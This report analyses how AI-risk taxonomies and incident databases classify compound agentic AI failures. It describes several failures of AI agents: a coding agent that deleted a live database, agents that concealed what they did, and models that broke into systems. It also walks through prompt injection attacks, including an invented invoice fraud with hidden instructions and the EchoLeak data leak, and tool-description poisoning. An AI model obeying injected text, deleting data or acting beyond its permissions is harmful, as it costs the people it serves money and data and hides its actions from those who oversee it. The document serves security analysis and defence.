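# How single-label risk taxonomies distort the picture of agentic AI failures

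## Agents, incidents and risk categories

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, code execution or databases. Organisations increasingly build agents into what the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) calls "mission-critical environments". An agent that fails there can delete files, leak data or send money, as well as give a wrong answer.

Public databases collect reports of AI agent failures, and security organisations publish lists of recurring weaknesses and attacks. These include the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE. Both the databases and the lists depend on taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories with rules for sorting things into them.

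An agent failure often has more than one cause, but counts, rankings and dashboards often include only one category per failure. An instruction hidden in an email does damage only if the agent follows it and has permission to act on it, and perhaps only if the person who should have checked did not. The taxonomy and the person filling in the form determine which of these facts is recorded.

### How an agent works

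Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies, lists the components around the model as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The code that joins these parts is called scaffolding, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats faults in it as a separate cause of incidents.

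The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding assembles a context, which is everything the model receives: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from memory, and any tool results so far. The model produces the next step, such as a request to search the mailbox for unpaid invoices. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then produces another step. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

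Permissions determine what an agent can do with each tool, so one agent can read a mailbox while another can also send email from it. Memory carries notes from one task into later ones, so a false note can cause harm weeks after the task that produced it. Some agents hand work to other agents and add the answers to their own context. The scaffolding can pause before risky actions until a person approves them.

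Some products with "agent" in their name do not work like this. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell the editors of that public archive to use the label only where the evidence shows consequential action over several steps. They do not consider a marketing label or access to a tool sufficient.

To locate a fault, it helps to divide the agent and the people around it into six layers.

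| Layer | What belongs to it | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model and its tendencies | It follows an instruction that it meets in a document |
| Context and memory | Everything the model receives, and the notes it keeps | A false note shapes later tasks |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent can reach and change | An agent that needs only to read supplier records can edit them |
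| Links between agents | Requests and answers that agents exchange | One agent acts on another's mistaken answer |
| Human oversight | Approvals, monitoring, the power to stop the agent | A reviewer approves a payment on poor evidence |
| Organisation | Policies, staffing, the choice of what to automate | No rule requires staff to confirm new bank details |

The risks in the joint guidance spread across much of this table. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they include flaws inherited from the model, exposure through tools and memory, cascading failures, excessive permissions and reduced accountability. Ezell and colleagues instead sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own cognitive errors, and warn that the line between system and context is sometimes unclear. The lines between the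 six layers are also unclear in places. For example, a malicious text is part of the context, but the tendency to obey it is part of the model.

### Prompt injection

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible instructions for the screening software to approve the applicant for an interview.

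The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Language models lack this separation because instructions and documents arrive in the same context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre describes current defences as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The centre suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

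On the confused-deputy view, a harmful prompt injection requires at least an agent with permissions the attacker can exploit and a text that misleads it, but the term "prompt injection" refers only to the text.

### From vulnerability to harm

An invented case shows how the other basic terms differ. A property company lets an agent handle invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, keep notes on suppliers, edit their records and prepare payments. A clerk must approve any payment above €5,000. An outsider emails a PDF invoice in the name of the company's lift contractor. The PDF contains instructions, in white text on a white page, to replace the contractor's bank details and to note that the contractor confirmed the change by phone. The agent does both. A week later, a genuine invoice for €18,000 arrives from the contractor, and the agent prepares the payment to the new account. The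 clerk sees the note about the phone call and approves the payment, and the company loses the money. Later that month, the agent prepares a €7,000 payment to the same account. The clerk approves it too, but a bank employee notices that the account holder's name does not match and stops the payment.

A **vulnerability** is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever does. The company had at least two from the day it switched the agent on, because the model followed text in attachments and the agent could change bank details by itself. An **attack technique** is a method of exploiting a weakness, here prompt injection through hidden text in an invoice. The **incident** is the event in which the AI system contributed to harm, here the €18,000 payment. The **harm** is the loss, which falls on the company and perhaps, for a while, on the unpaid contractor. The €7,000 payment is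 a **near miss** because the same chain of events almost finished but caused no loss.

Databases define near misses differently. Atherton and McGregor require that whatever prevented the harm be independent of the AI system. If a worker stops a robot by cutting the power, the event is a near miss, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The bank employee meets this requirement, but if a check built into the agent had blocked the payment, the event would probably fall outside the database.

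A contributing cause is a condition or event without which a loss would not have happened, or would have been less likely or smaller. The contributing causes here included the hidden text, the model's compliance with it, the permission to edit bank details, the false note in memory, the clerk's trust in that note, and the lack of a rule that staff must phone the contractor themselves. A failure that needed two or more such causes together is a compound failure. If the causes lie in different layers, it is also a cross-layer failure. In this case, they lie in every layer except the links between agents.

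### Three definitions of an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted one that covers both harm and near misses. Legislators have written narrower definitions, and three large public incident collections each use different wording.

An entry in the AI Incident Database is an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The editors look for a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Weaknesses that nobody has exploited go into a separate class called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this class after a backlog of such reports had built up.

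The OECD runs an automated monitor of world news for AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that has led to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository, counts an event as an incident only if it comes to public notice. Its definition, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), also requires the event to be sudden and to amount to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption. The harm may be actual or potential. The version in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) has no clause about harm.

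Applied to the invented case and two variations on it, these definitions give different results.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The €18,000 loss, reported in the press | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| The same loss, which the company keeps secret | Fits the definition, but editors have no public source | Fits the definition, but the monitor finds no news | Not an incident |
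| The €7,000 payment that the bank stops, reported in the press | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Arguably an incident, if it amounts to a disruption |
| A researcher shows on a test system that the trick works | Issue | Arguably a hazard | Probably not an incident |

Incident definitions also differ in how well they cover slow harm. A screening agent that disadvantages a group of applicants over a year fits easily under the OECD's definition, which includes a "series of events", but less easily under one that requires a sudden event.

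In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Counting hazards along with incidents raises the OECD figure by 58 per cent. The gap between the two databases is harder to interpret because they also gather material differently. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and human editors. The OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can be recorded as a new one.

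### Four ways to record the same incident

Once an event is in a database, someone has to categorize it. Suppose the categories are prompt injection, excessive permissions, corrupted memory, inadequate oversight and financial fraud. The evidence about the €18,000 payment supports all five.

| Type of record | Entry for the €18,000 payment | What enters the count |
|---|---|---|
| Single-label | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
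| Primary-label | Prompt injection (primary); excessive permissions; corrupted memory; inadequate oversight; financial fraud | Prompt injection |
| Multi-label | Prompt injection; excessive permissions; corrupted memory; inadequate oversight; financial fraud | All five categories |
| Multi-axis | *How did it begin?* Hidden text in an invoice. *Was it deliberate?* Yes, by an outsider. *Which layers were at fault?* Model; context and memory; tools and permissions; human oversight; organisation. *What harm followed?* Financial loss. | The answers to each question, separately |

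A single-label record keeps only one category, and the others can be recovered only from the original reports. A record with a primary label also keeps the other categories, but a chart of primary labels looks the same as a chart of single-label records. A multi-label record keeps every category that the evidence supports.

The plain list of five categories mixes different kinds of description. "Prompt injection" describes how an incident began, "excessive permissions" a condition that already existed, and "financial fraud" the outcome, yet the list treats them as alternatives. A multi-axis record separates them. Each axis is a question to be answered for every incident, with its own set of possible answers, and may allow one answer or several.

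Existing taxonomies already use some of these forms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) builds its list of harms from AIAAIC's collection and lets annotators assign an incident every harm they identify. Annotators also mark each harm as actual or potential, which amounts to a small second axis.

### Mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive

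Keeping one category loses least when the categories have two properties. They are mutually exclusive if no incident fits more than one of them, and collectively exhaustive if every incident fits at least one. In symbols, with *I* for the set of all incidents and *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ for the categories:

- mutually exclusive: *C*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*
- collectively exhaustive: *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₖ = *I*

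If both conditions hold, every incident has exactly one category and the category counts add up to the number of incidents. Sorting incidents by the month they began works this way, but the five categories above overlap, as the invoice case shows, and leave gaps. For example, an agent that misreads an ordinary request and deletes the wrong folder, using only the access it needed, may fit none of them.

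A category called "other" makes any taxonomy exhaustive, and a tie-breaking rule makes its categories mutually exclusive. When a type of occurrence could fall under two or more top-level groupings, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau files it under the most common one, according to its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. The OECD's monitor settles disagreement by majority. If its software classes an event as an incident but then classes two of the three news articles about it as describing a hazard, the monitor records the event as a hazard. Such rules give each event a single category, even if it fits several.

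Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy of AI incidents can truly have both properties, and ask whether such a scheme would become too coarse to be informative. Atherton and McGregor do not try to give both properties to their three broad lenses of misuse, failure and security. They describe the lenses as aids to analysis and say that more than one can apply to the same event. The invoice case is both a failure, because the agent acted contrary to its task, and a security incident, because an attacker exploited its permissions.

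Losing a category matters when someone acts on the record. A manager at the property company who reads only "prompt injection" will probably look for a filter that detects hidden text. One who reads the multi-axis record may also remove the agent's ability to edit bank details, or have a clerk phone the contractor, which costs almost nothing. If the label serves only to send the report to the security team, one category may be enough. Assessing a single-label record therefore means asking which facts about the failure it leaves out, and whether those facts would have changed the decisions of the people who rely on it.

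## What the main taxonomies classify and where they overlap

The information a label leaves out depends on its taxonomy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. The most important ones for agents come from security organisations, Microsoft and the groups that run or annotate incident databases. Some list risks that a builder should plan for, some break attacks into steps, and some describe harm after it has happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own taxonomy, warns that errors, harms, risks and failures of function "are not interchangeable".

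### The ten ASI codes

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as a starting point for people who build and defend agents. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe each risk in a phrase in the launch post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines the first four more fully. Each risk has a code. OWASP does not group the codes by kind, but each identifies a recognisable aspect of a failure.

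| Code | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | What was the attack? |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | What did the agent do? |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, escalates or leaks access that it inherited | Whose authority did it use? |
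| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or other outside component is compromised | Where was the compromise? |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language ends up running code | What was the technical effect? |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Where did the fault persist? |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Fake messages misdirect other agents | Which link failed? |
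| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal passes through automated steps and its effects grow | How did the fault spread? |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | How did a person respond? |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on aims of its own or conceals what it does | Was the agent itself misaligned? |

Two categories are mutually exclusive by definition only if they are competing answers to the same question. ASI01 concerns how an attacker gains influence and ASI09 concerns how a person reacts, so one failure can easily involve both. In the €18,000 invoice fraud, hidden text redirected the agent (ASI01), the agent used a legitimate tool to replace the bank details (ASI02), a false note stayed in its memory (ASI06), and the clerk approved the payment because of that note (ASI09). Choosing only the "best" code would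 leave out three of these facts.

If each code is a separate yes-or-no question, an incident can have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the ten codes, from none to all ten. A single-label record can express only ten of these. Many of the others may never occur, but a single code cannot express the invoice fraud.

A simpler reason for overlap is that one code's definition can include causes that other codes cover. TechRepublic's definition of ASI02 gives excessive privilege and poisoned inputs as reasons an agent misuses a tool. Excessive privilege is close to ASI03, and a poisoned input is a common route to ASI01 or ASI06, so an incident that fits ASI02 will often fit another code too.

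This overlap does little harm in a list for builders, because a team that checks its defences against all ten codes loses nothing if two of them lead to the same repair. It becomes a problem when someone uses the codes to sort events.

### One code in the launch post, several in the tracker

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give real examples for six of the ten codes, each under only one code. EchoLeak, an exploit in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data without a click from the user, illustrates ASI01. An exploit of GitHub's connector for AI agents illustrates ASI04, and the deletion of a company's database by Replit's coding agent illustrates ASI10. One code per example is enough in a blog post, where the example only has to make the code vivid. Others then repeat the pairings as if they were classifications. The security company NeuralTrust,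 for example, tells its readers that ASI01 "maps to EchoLeak" and ASI10 to the Replit case.

OWASP also keeps a tracker of agentic exploits and incidents in its public code repository, which classifies the same cases differently. By May 2026, the tracker listed EchoLeak under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06, and a weakness in OpenAI's browsing agent Operator under seven codes. Some entries have only one code, such as a file-upload flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise, listed under ASI05.

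The GitHub exploit is the most awkward case. The launch post gives it one code, ASI04. The tracker gives what appears to be the same exploit five codes (ASI01, ASI02, ASI06, ASI07 and ASI08), but not ASI04. A reader who knew the exploit only from the launch post would look for the fault in a compromised component, while the tracker describes an instruction in a public GitHub issue that led an agent to leak private code.

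### The OWASP list for language models

OWASP (2026) published a separate Top 10 on 3 August 2026 for applications built on large language models, whether or not they act as agents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Below them are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unlimited use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and poor handling of the model's output.

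The top three entries alone mix an attack, a harm and a condition that exists before anything goes wrong. All three apply when an agent with too much access reads a malicious email and sends a customer's file to a stranger.

OWASP links this list to its agentic list, to ATLAS, to the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses and to guidance from the US standards agency NIST. These links help people translate between schemes, but they cannot add a distinction that the categories lack. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with leaks of personal data. They found a counterpart for that risk in seven outside frameworks, of which four were exact matches, two were close and one was narrow. Their own taxonomy separates three ways such a leak can happen. A model may reveal data that someone entered earlier, reproduce data from its training, or mix up different customers' data.

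The difference affects how they rate a leak's severity. In their tests, a leak of memorised training data gets the highest rating when it occurs in 30 per cent of trials, while a leak of data that a user entered gets that rating only at 60 per cent. They reason that a user who entered the data is at least somewhat aware of the exposure. An auditor could not work out which threshold to apply from the label "privacy leak" alone.

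### Attack steps in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is organised around the attacker's aims and methods. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as getting in (initial access), staying in (persistence), stealing passwords (credential access) and carrying data out (exfiltration). Below the tactics are techniques, which are methods for achieving those aims, and sub-techniques. Each technique also has a maturity rating, which separates methods that are merely feasible from those that researchers have demonstrated or attackers have used.

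The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, an automated copy of the May 2026 version, has 101 techniques, so the higher figure probably includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a single project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, which keeps the catalogue useful to defenders. But an analyst who tagged incidents a year ago chose from a shorter list, so a rise in incidents tagged with a new technique may only reflect when that technique was added.

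ATLAS departs most from single-label practice in its case studies, which present each attack as numbered steps, each with its own tactic. In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a case study shown on the third-party website Prompt Risk DB, a team gathers information about a machine-learning model. It then enters the network with a valid account, collects the model file and training data, takes them out of the network and uses them to prepare its attack. Those five steps fall under five different tactics, and the whole case connects to eight techniques.

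A single act can serve several tactics. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent released the month before, and identified seven techniques it considered unique to that tool. One injected instruction could turn the model into what MITRE calls a "persistent, automated command & control implant". The attacker would gain both a lasting foothold and a way to send further orders, which are separate tactics in ATLAS. MITRE acknowledges such overlaps in its definitions, noting for example that privilege escalation techniques "often overlap with Persistence techniques".

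ATLAS techniques also differ in what they describe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, compares ATLAS entries with its own scheme and notes that "AI agent tool poisoning" describes the delivery channel and the stage of the attack, "agentic resource consumption" describes the attacker's goal, and "AI agent clickbait" describes the target and the delivery channel. These differences matter less in ATLAS than in a single-label record because an ATLAS case study can include all of these entries.

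ATLAS is limited in a different way because it catalogues what adversaries do. It is of little use for the Replit deletion, which involved no adversary. In the invoice fraud, an analyst could use it to record the hidden instruction and the poisoned memory. The clerk's approval and the missing rule about phone calls would not fit naturally, since neither was an act of the attacker. A record can therefore have many labels and still omit whole layers of a failure.

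### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes for agents in April 2025. Its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, drafted it from internal tests, refined it with other Microsoft groups and then interviewed outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, such as unequal service to different users. It also distinguishes failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more serious.

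The revision of June 2026, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes, draws on a further year of tests and adds seven failure modes:

- agentic supply chain compromise, in which an outside component brings in harmful instructions
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's aim
- inter-agent trust escalation, in which one agent claims a false identity or false permissions
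- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- session context contamination, in which early input biases later steps
- MCP / plugin abuse, which covers attacks on the protocols that connect agents to tools
- capability or architecture disclosure, in which the agent reveals how it works

Microsoft added goal hijacking because the first version of its taxonomy did not sufficiently separate the mechanism of a compromise from the attacker's objective. But the new list includes both mechanisms and objectives, so an attack can still fall under one of each.

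The entries on supply chains and MCP overlap even more directly. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. A tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to determine what the tool does. If an attacker hides an instruction in that description, the model may follow it. Microsoft's definition of supply chain compromise includes harmful instructions in third-party components, including tool definitions, and its definition of MCP / plugin abuse includes "tool description poisoning". A third-party tool with a harmful instruction hidden in its description therefore fits both definitions.

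| Event | Supply chain compromise? | MCP / plugin abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A company downloads a prompt template with a hidden instruction in it | Yes | No |
| A company installs an MCP tool from a public registry, and its description contains a hidden instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An employee hides an instruction in the description of a tool on the company's own MCP server | Probably not | Yes |

Neither category contains the other, so merging them would lose useful information about the component's origin or the protocol that the attack exploits. But if a form allows only one category, an analyst classifying the tool from the public registry must discard one of two correct answers, and two careful analysts could easily discard different ones.

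Microsoft recommends that builders check whether each failure mode could occur in their system, and does not ask them to choose just one. Its testers often found prompt injection and memory poisoning together. Wang and colleagues point out that the taxonomy is for anticipating failures rather than classifying observed ones. An organisation that uses it as a drop-down menu for incident reports is using it for a different purpose.

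### Causes and harms in the incident databases

Incident databases run into the sorting problem directly because their entries describe events. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies at once to deal with this. Sidhu and colleagues trace this design to the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also report that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the full database, so a chart based on one may cover only the incidents its annotators classified.

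Pittaras and McGregor developed one of the hosted taxonomies, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). Annotators record what the AI system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used (such as a transformer network), and which technical failure caused the incident (such as bias in the data). They mark each label as "known" or "potential". The "potential" marking is useful for agents because annotators may know from a news report that an agent deleted files, but not why.

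The harm framework from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, starts with an event's outcome. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. For the invoice fraud, an annotator would record a tangible financial loss that has occurred. That label would be just as correct if the thief had used a forged letter and no agent had been involved. The GMF record would include more about the agent but less about who lost what.

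The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy separately classifies the entity responsible, the intention and the timing. The domain taxonomy sorts cases by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which covers privacy leaks. Sidhu and colleagues group the causal taxonomy with GMF because both describe why an incident occurred, and the domain taxonomy with CSET's framework because both describe the harm. They think it is useful for a repository to use both kinds together.

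A form with several axes can still reduce a compound failure to one cause on the axis that matters most. In the invoice fraud, the outsider wrote the instruction, the agent changed the bank details, and the clerk approved the payment. If the causal taxonomy allows only one answer to its question about the entity, an annotator must choose between a human and an AI system.

Under the OECD's definition, an event is an incident if it leads to "any of" four groups of harm, so one incident can fall into several groups. AIAAIC's taxonomy has nine types of harm, and its annotators can also choose several. Both describe the result of a failure far better than how it happened.

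The choice of database also affects which agent failures an analyst sees. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues found 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database. Among records with "agent" in the title, they compared 20 from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, and only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20 per cent) appeared in both. The sample is small, but it suggests that two charts of "agent incidents" may differ because they cover different events, regardless of how those events are labelled.

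| Scheme | Made by | What it sorts | Categories one case may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Ten security risks of agents | One per example in the launch post; as many as seven in the tracker |
| LLM Top 10 (2026) | OWASP | Ten security risks of language-model applications | Several can fit; the list ranks risks and is not an incident form |
| ATLAS | MITRE and industry partners | Attackers' aims and methods | A tactic for each step, so usually several |
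| Failure modes in agentic AI | Microsoft | Ways an agent can fail | Every mode that could occur in the system |
| GMF | Pittaras and McGregor | Goal, technology and technical failure | Labels on each of three questions |
| CSET harm framework | Georgetown's CSET | Kind of harm and whether it has occurred | Answers to several questions |
| Causal taxonomy | MIT AI Risk Repository | Entity, intention and timing | An answer to each of three questions |
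| Domain taxonomy | MIT AI Risk Repository | Subject of the risk | Several can fit; a chart split by domain favours one |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Incident or hazard, and harm | One status; any of four groups of harm |
| AIAAIC harms taxonomy | AIAAIC team and outside researchers | Nine types of harm | Every harm that annotators identify |

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

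A single-label scheme also needs categories that cover every incident. In a related test, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security and governance frameworks with a list of threats to multi-agent systems.

To build the list, the team first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and explain how each differs from the known risks of a stand-alone model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional certified in agentic AI reviewed the results, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final taxonomy sorts 193 threats into nine categories. Four closely resemble entries in the OWASP lists: injection, memory poisoning, data leakage and the exploitation of trust. The other five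 cover agent-tool coupling; identity and provenance; non-determinism; timing and monitoring; and workflow architecture.

Nguyen and colleagues scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale and set an average of 2 as the minimum they expected. Non-determinism, a model's tendency to act differently on the same input, had the lowest average across the 16 frameworks at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the wider project behind the ASI codes, scored highest overall at 65.3 per cent. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office scored highest on system development and operation.

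OWASP's 65.3 per cent may be its average score on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3, rather than the share of the whole that it covers. That reading would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category, because a framework that covers less than half of every category cannot cover 65 per cent of the whole. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33 per cent. If no coverage counted as 0 per cent and full coverage as 100 per cent, OWASP would score about 48 per cent and the average for non-determinism would be about 12 per cent.

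The study is reasonable evidence that large gaps exist, but weaker evidence of their exact size. An AI model proposed the threats, and the selection rule favoured those that older frameworks had not addressed, so general frameworks were bound to score badly. The scores also measure whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether an analyst could file an incident under one of its categories.

The nine categories mix different kinds of things, as do the schemes they are used to test. Injection is an attack, data leakage is an outcome and non-determinism is a property of the model. Approval fatigue occurs when people faced with too many requests approve them without looking. Nguyen and colleagues put it under agent-tool coupling, but its nearest relative in OWASP's list is probably ASI09, which concerns human trust. An analyst who combined counts from the two schemes would find the same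 human failure under a technical heading in one and a human heading in the other.

### Where several labels become one

Most of these taxonomies allow a case to have several categories. People tend to reduce it to one later, when they mark a primary label, draw a chart, rank risks or set up software to sort reports.

In March 2025 an attacker broke into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an autonomous trading agent, and queued two prompts that made it transfer 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. In *ASI Tracker*, the pseudonymous contributor ppcvote (2026) proposed that OWASP's tracker list the case under both ASI03 and ASI01, because the stolen access and the injected prompts "were necessary for the loss". ppcvote also calls the case "ASI03-primary" and notes that press coverage sometimes implies ASI01. If both causes were necessary, the loss itself gives no reason to rank one above the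 other, so the ranking has to rest on something else, such as which came first or which team should respond.

The order of codes can also create a primary label by accident. For AIXBT, ppcvote put the more important code first, listing ASI03 before ASI01. The tracker's entry for EchoLeak lists its codes in numerical order. A program that kept only the first code of each entry would keep the more important code for AIXBT but merely the lowest-numbered one for EchoLeak, and ASI01 would gain cases because of its number.

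Bar charts of category counts don't show which labels occur together, even when the underlying records have every label. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, links its entries to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS and displays bar charts for the OWASP categories. Suppose one collection of 200 incidents has 100 that combine prompt injection with excessive permissions and 100 that involve neither. A second collection of 200 has 100 that involve only prompt injection and 100 that involve only excessive permissions. Both produce two bars of 100, although removing the excessive permissions might have prevented many of the injection cases in the first collection and would have prevented none in the second.

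Prompt Risk DB adds a similar summary to the Azure case. It labels AI attack staging "dominant" because that tactic appears in two steps. That count depends on how finely the case study divides the attack. If the case study had split the theft of the model and data into three steps, exfiltration would have been dominant for the same attack. The website does show the full sequence below the summary.

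OWASP's 2026 list of language-model risks ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third, although the two can contribute to the same failure. In a release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the list as the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He singles out excessive agency and advises companies to limit what "a fooled agent can reach". This advice involves both risks, because the agent has to be fooled before its reach does damage, and it is often fooled by prompt injection.

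The same automatic classifier can record several labels for an incident in one field and only one in another, depending on what its designers set it to record. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes software that uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's framework, and MIT's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT warns that the counts overlap because one incident can cause several harms, and that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. The tracker's timeline, by contrast, lets readers split incidents by "primary AI purpose", a field in which the software records only one purpose per incident.

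## Three agent failures traced step by step

Public accounts of three agent failures are detailed enough to trace each from the first condition to the outcome and show what a single ASI code leaves out. In EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved. In the third, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests.

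OWASP's descriptions are short, so analysts can disagree about which codes fit a case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by stating the minimum evidence an analyst needs for each code. For instance, ASI09 applies only if a person relied on wrong output and then took the consequential action. The codes given for the three cases come from applying these rules to the public accounts, not from the registry's own entries.

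### An email that could make Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open and placing what it finds in the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this search with a single email. The team told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May. The details became public on 11 June.

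Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public accounts and matched six steps to OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications.

| Step | Layer | Reddy and Gujral's category |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email with instructions worded as ordinary business, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses them | Context and memory | Prompt injection |
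| An employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material | Context and memory; tools and permissions | Excessive agency |
| The model follows the email and puts confidential details into an outside link in its answer, which the output filter misses | Model; tools and permissions | Insecure output handling |
| The answer also calls for an outside image, which the employee's program tries to load without a click | Tools and permissions | Sensitive information disclosure |
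| A Microsoft service that the program trusts passes the request on, and the data reaches the outsider | Tools and permissions | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |
| The answer does not mention the email, so the employee has no reason to suspect it | Human oversight | Overreliance |

The six steps fall under five different categories. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that, even before the attack began, Copilot's default configuration probably left most organisations exposed, although they could set it to ignore external email. Counting that default, which belongs to the organisation layer, the causes lie in every layer except the links between agents.

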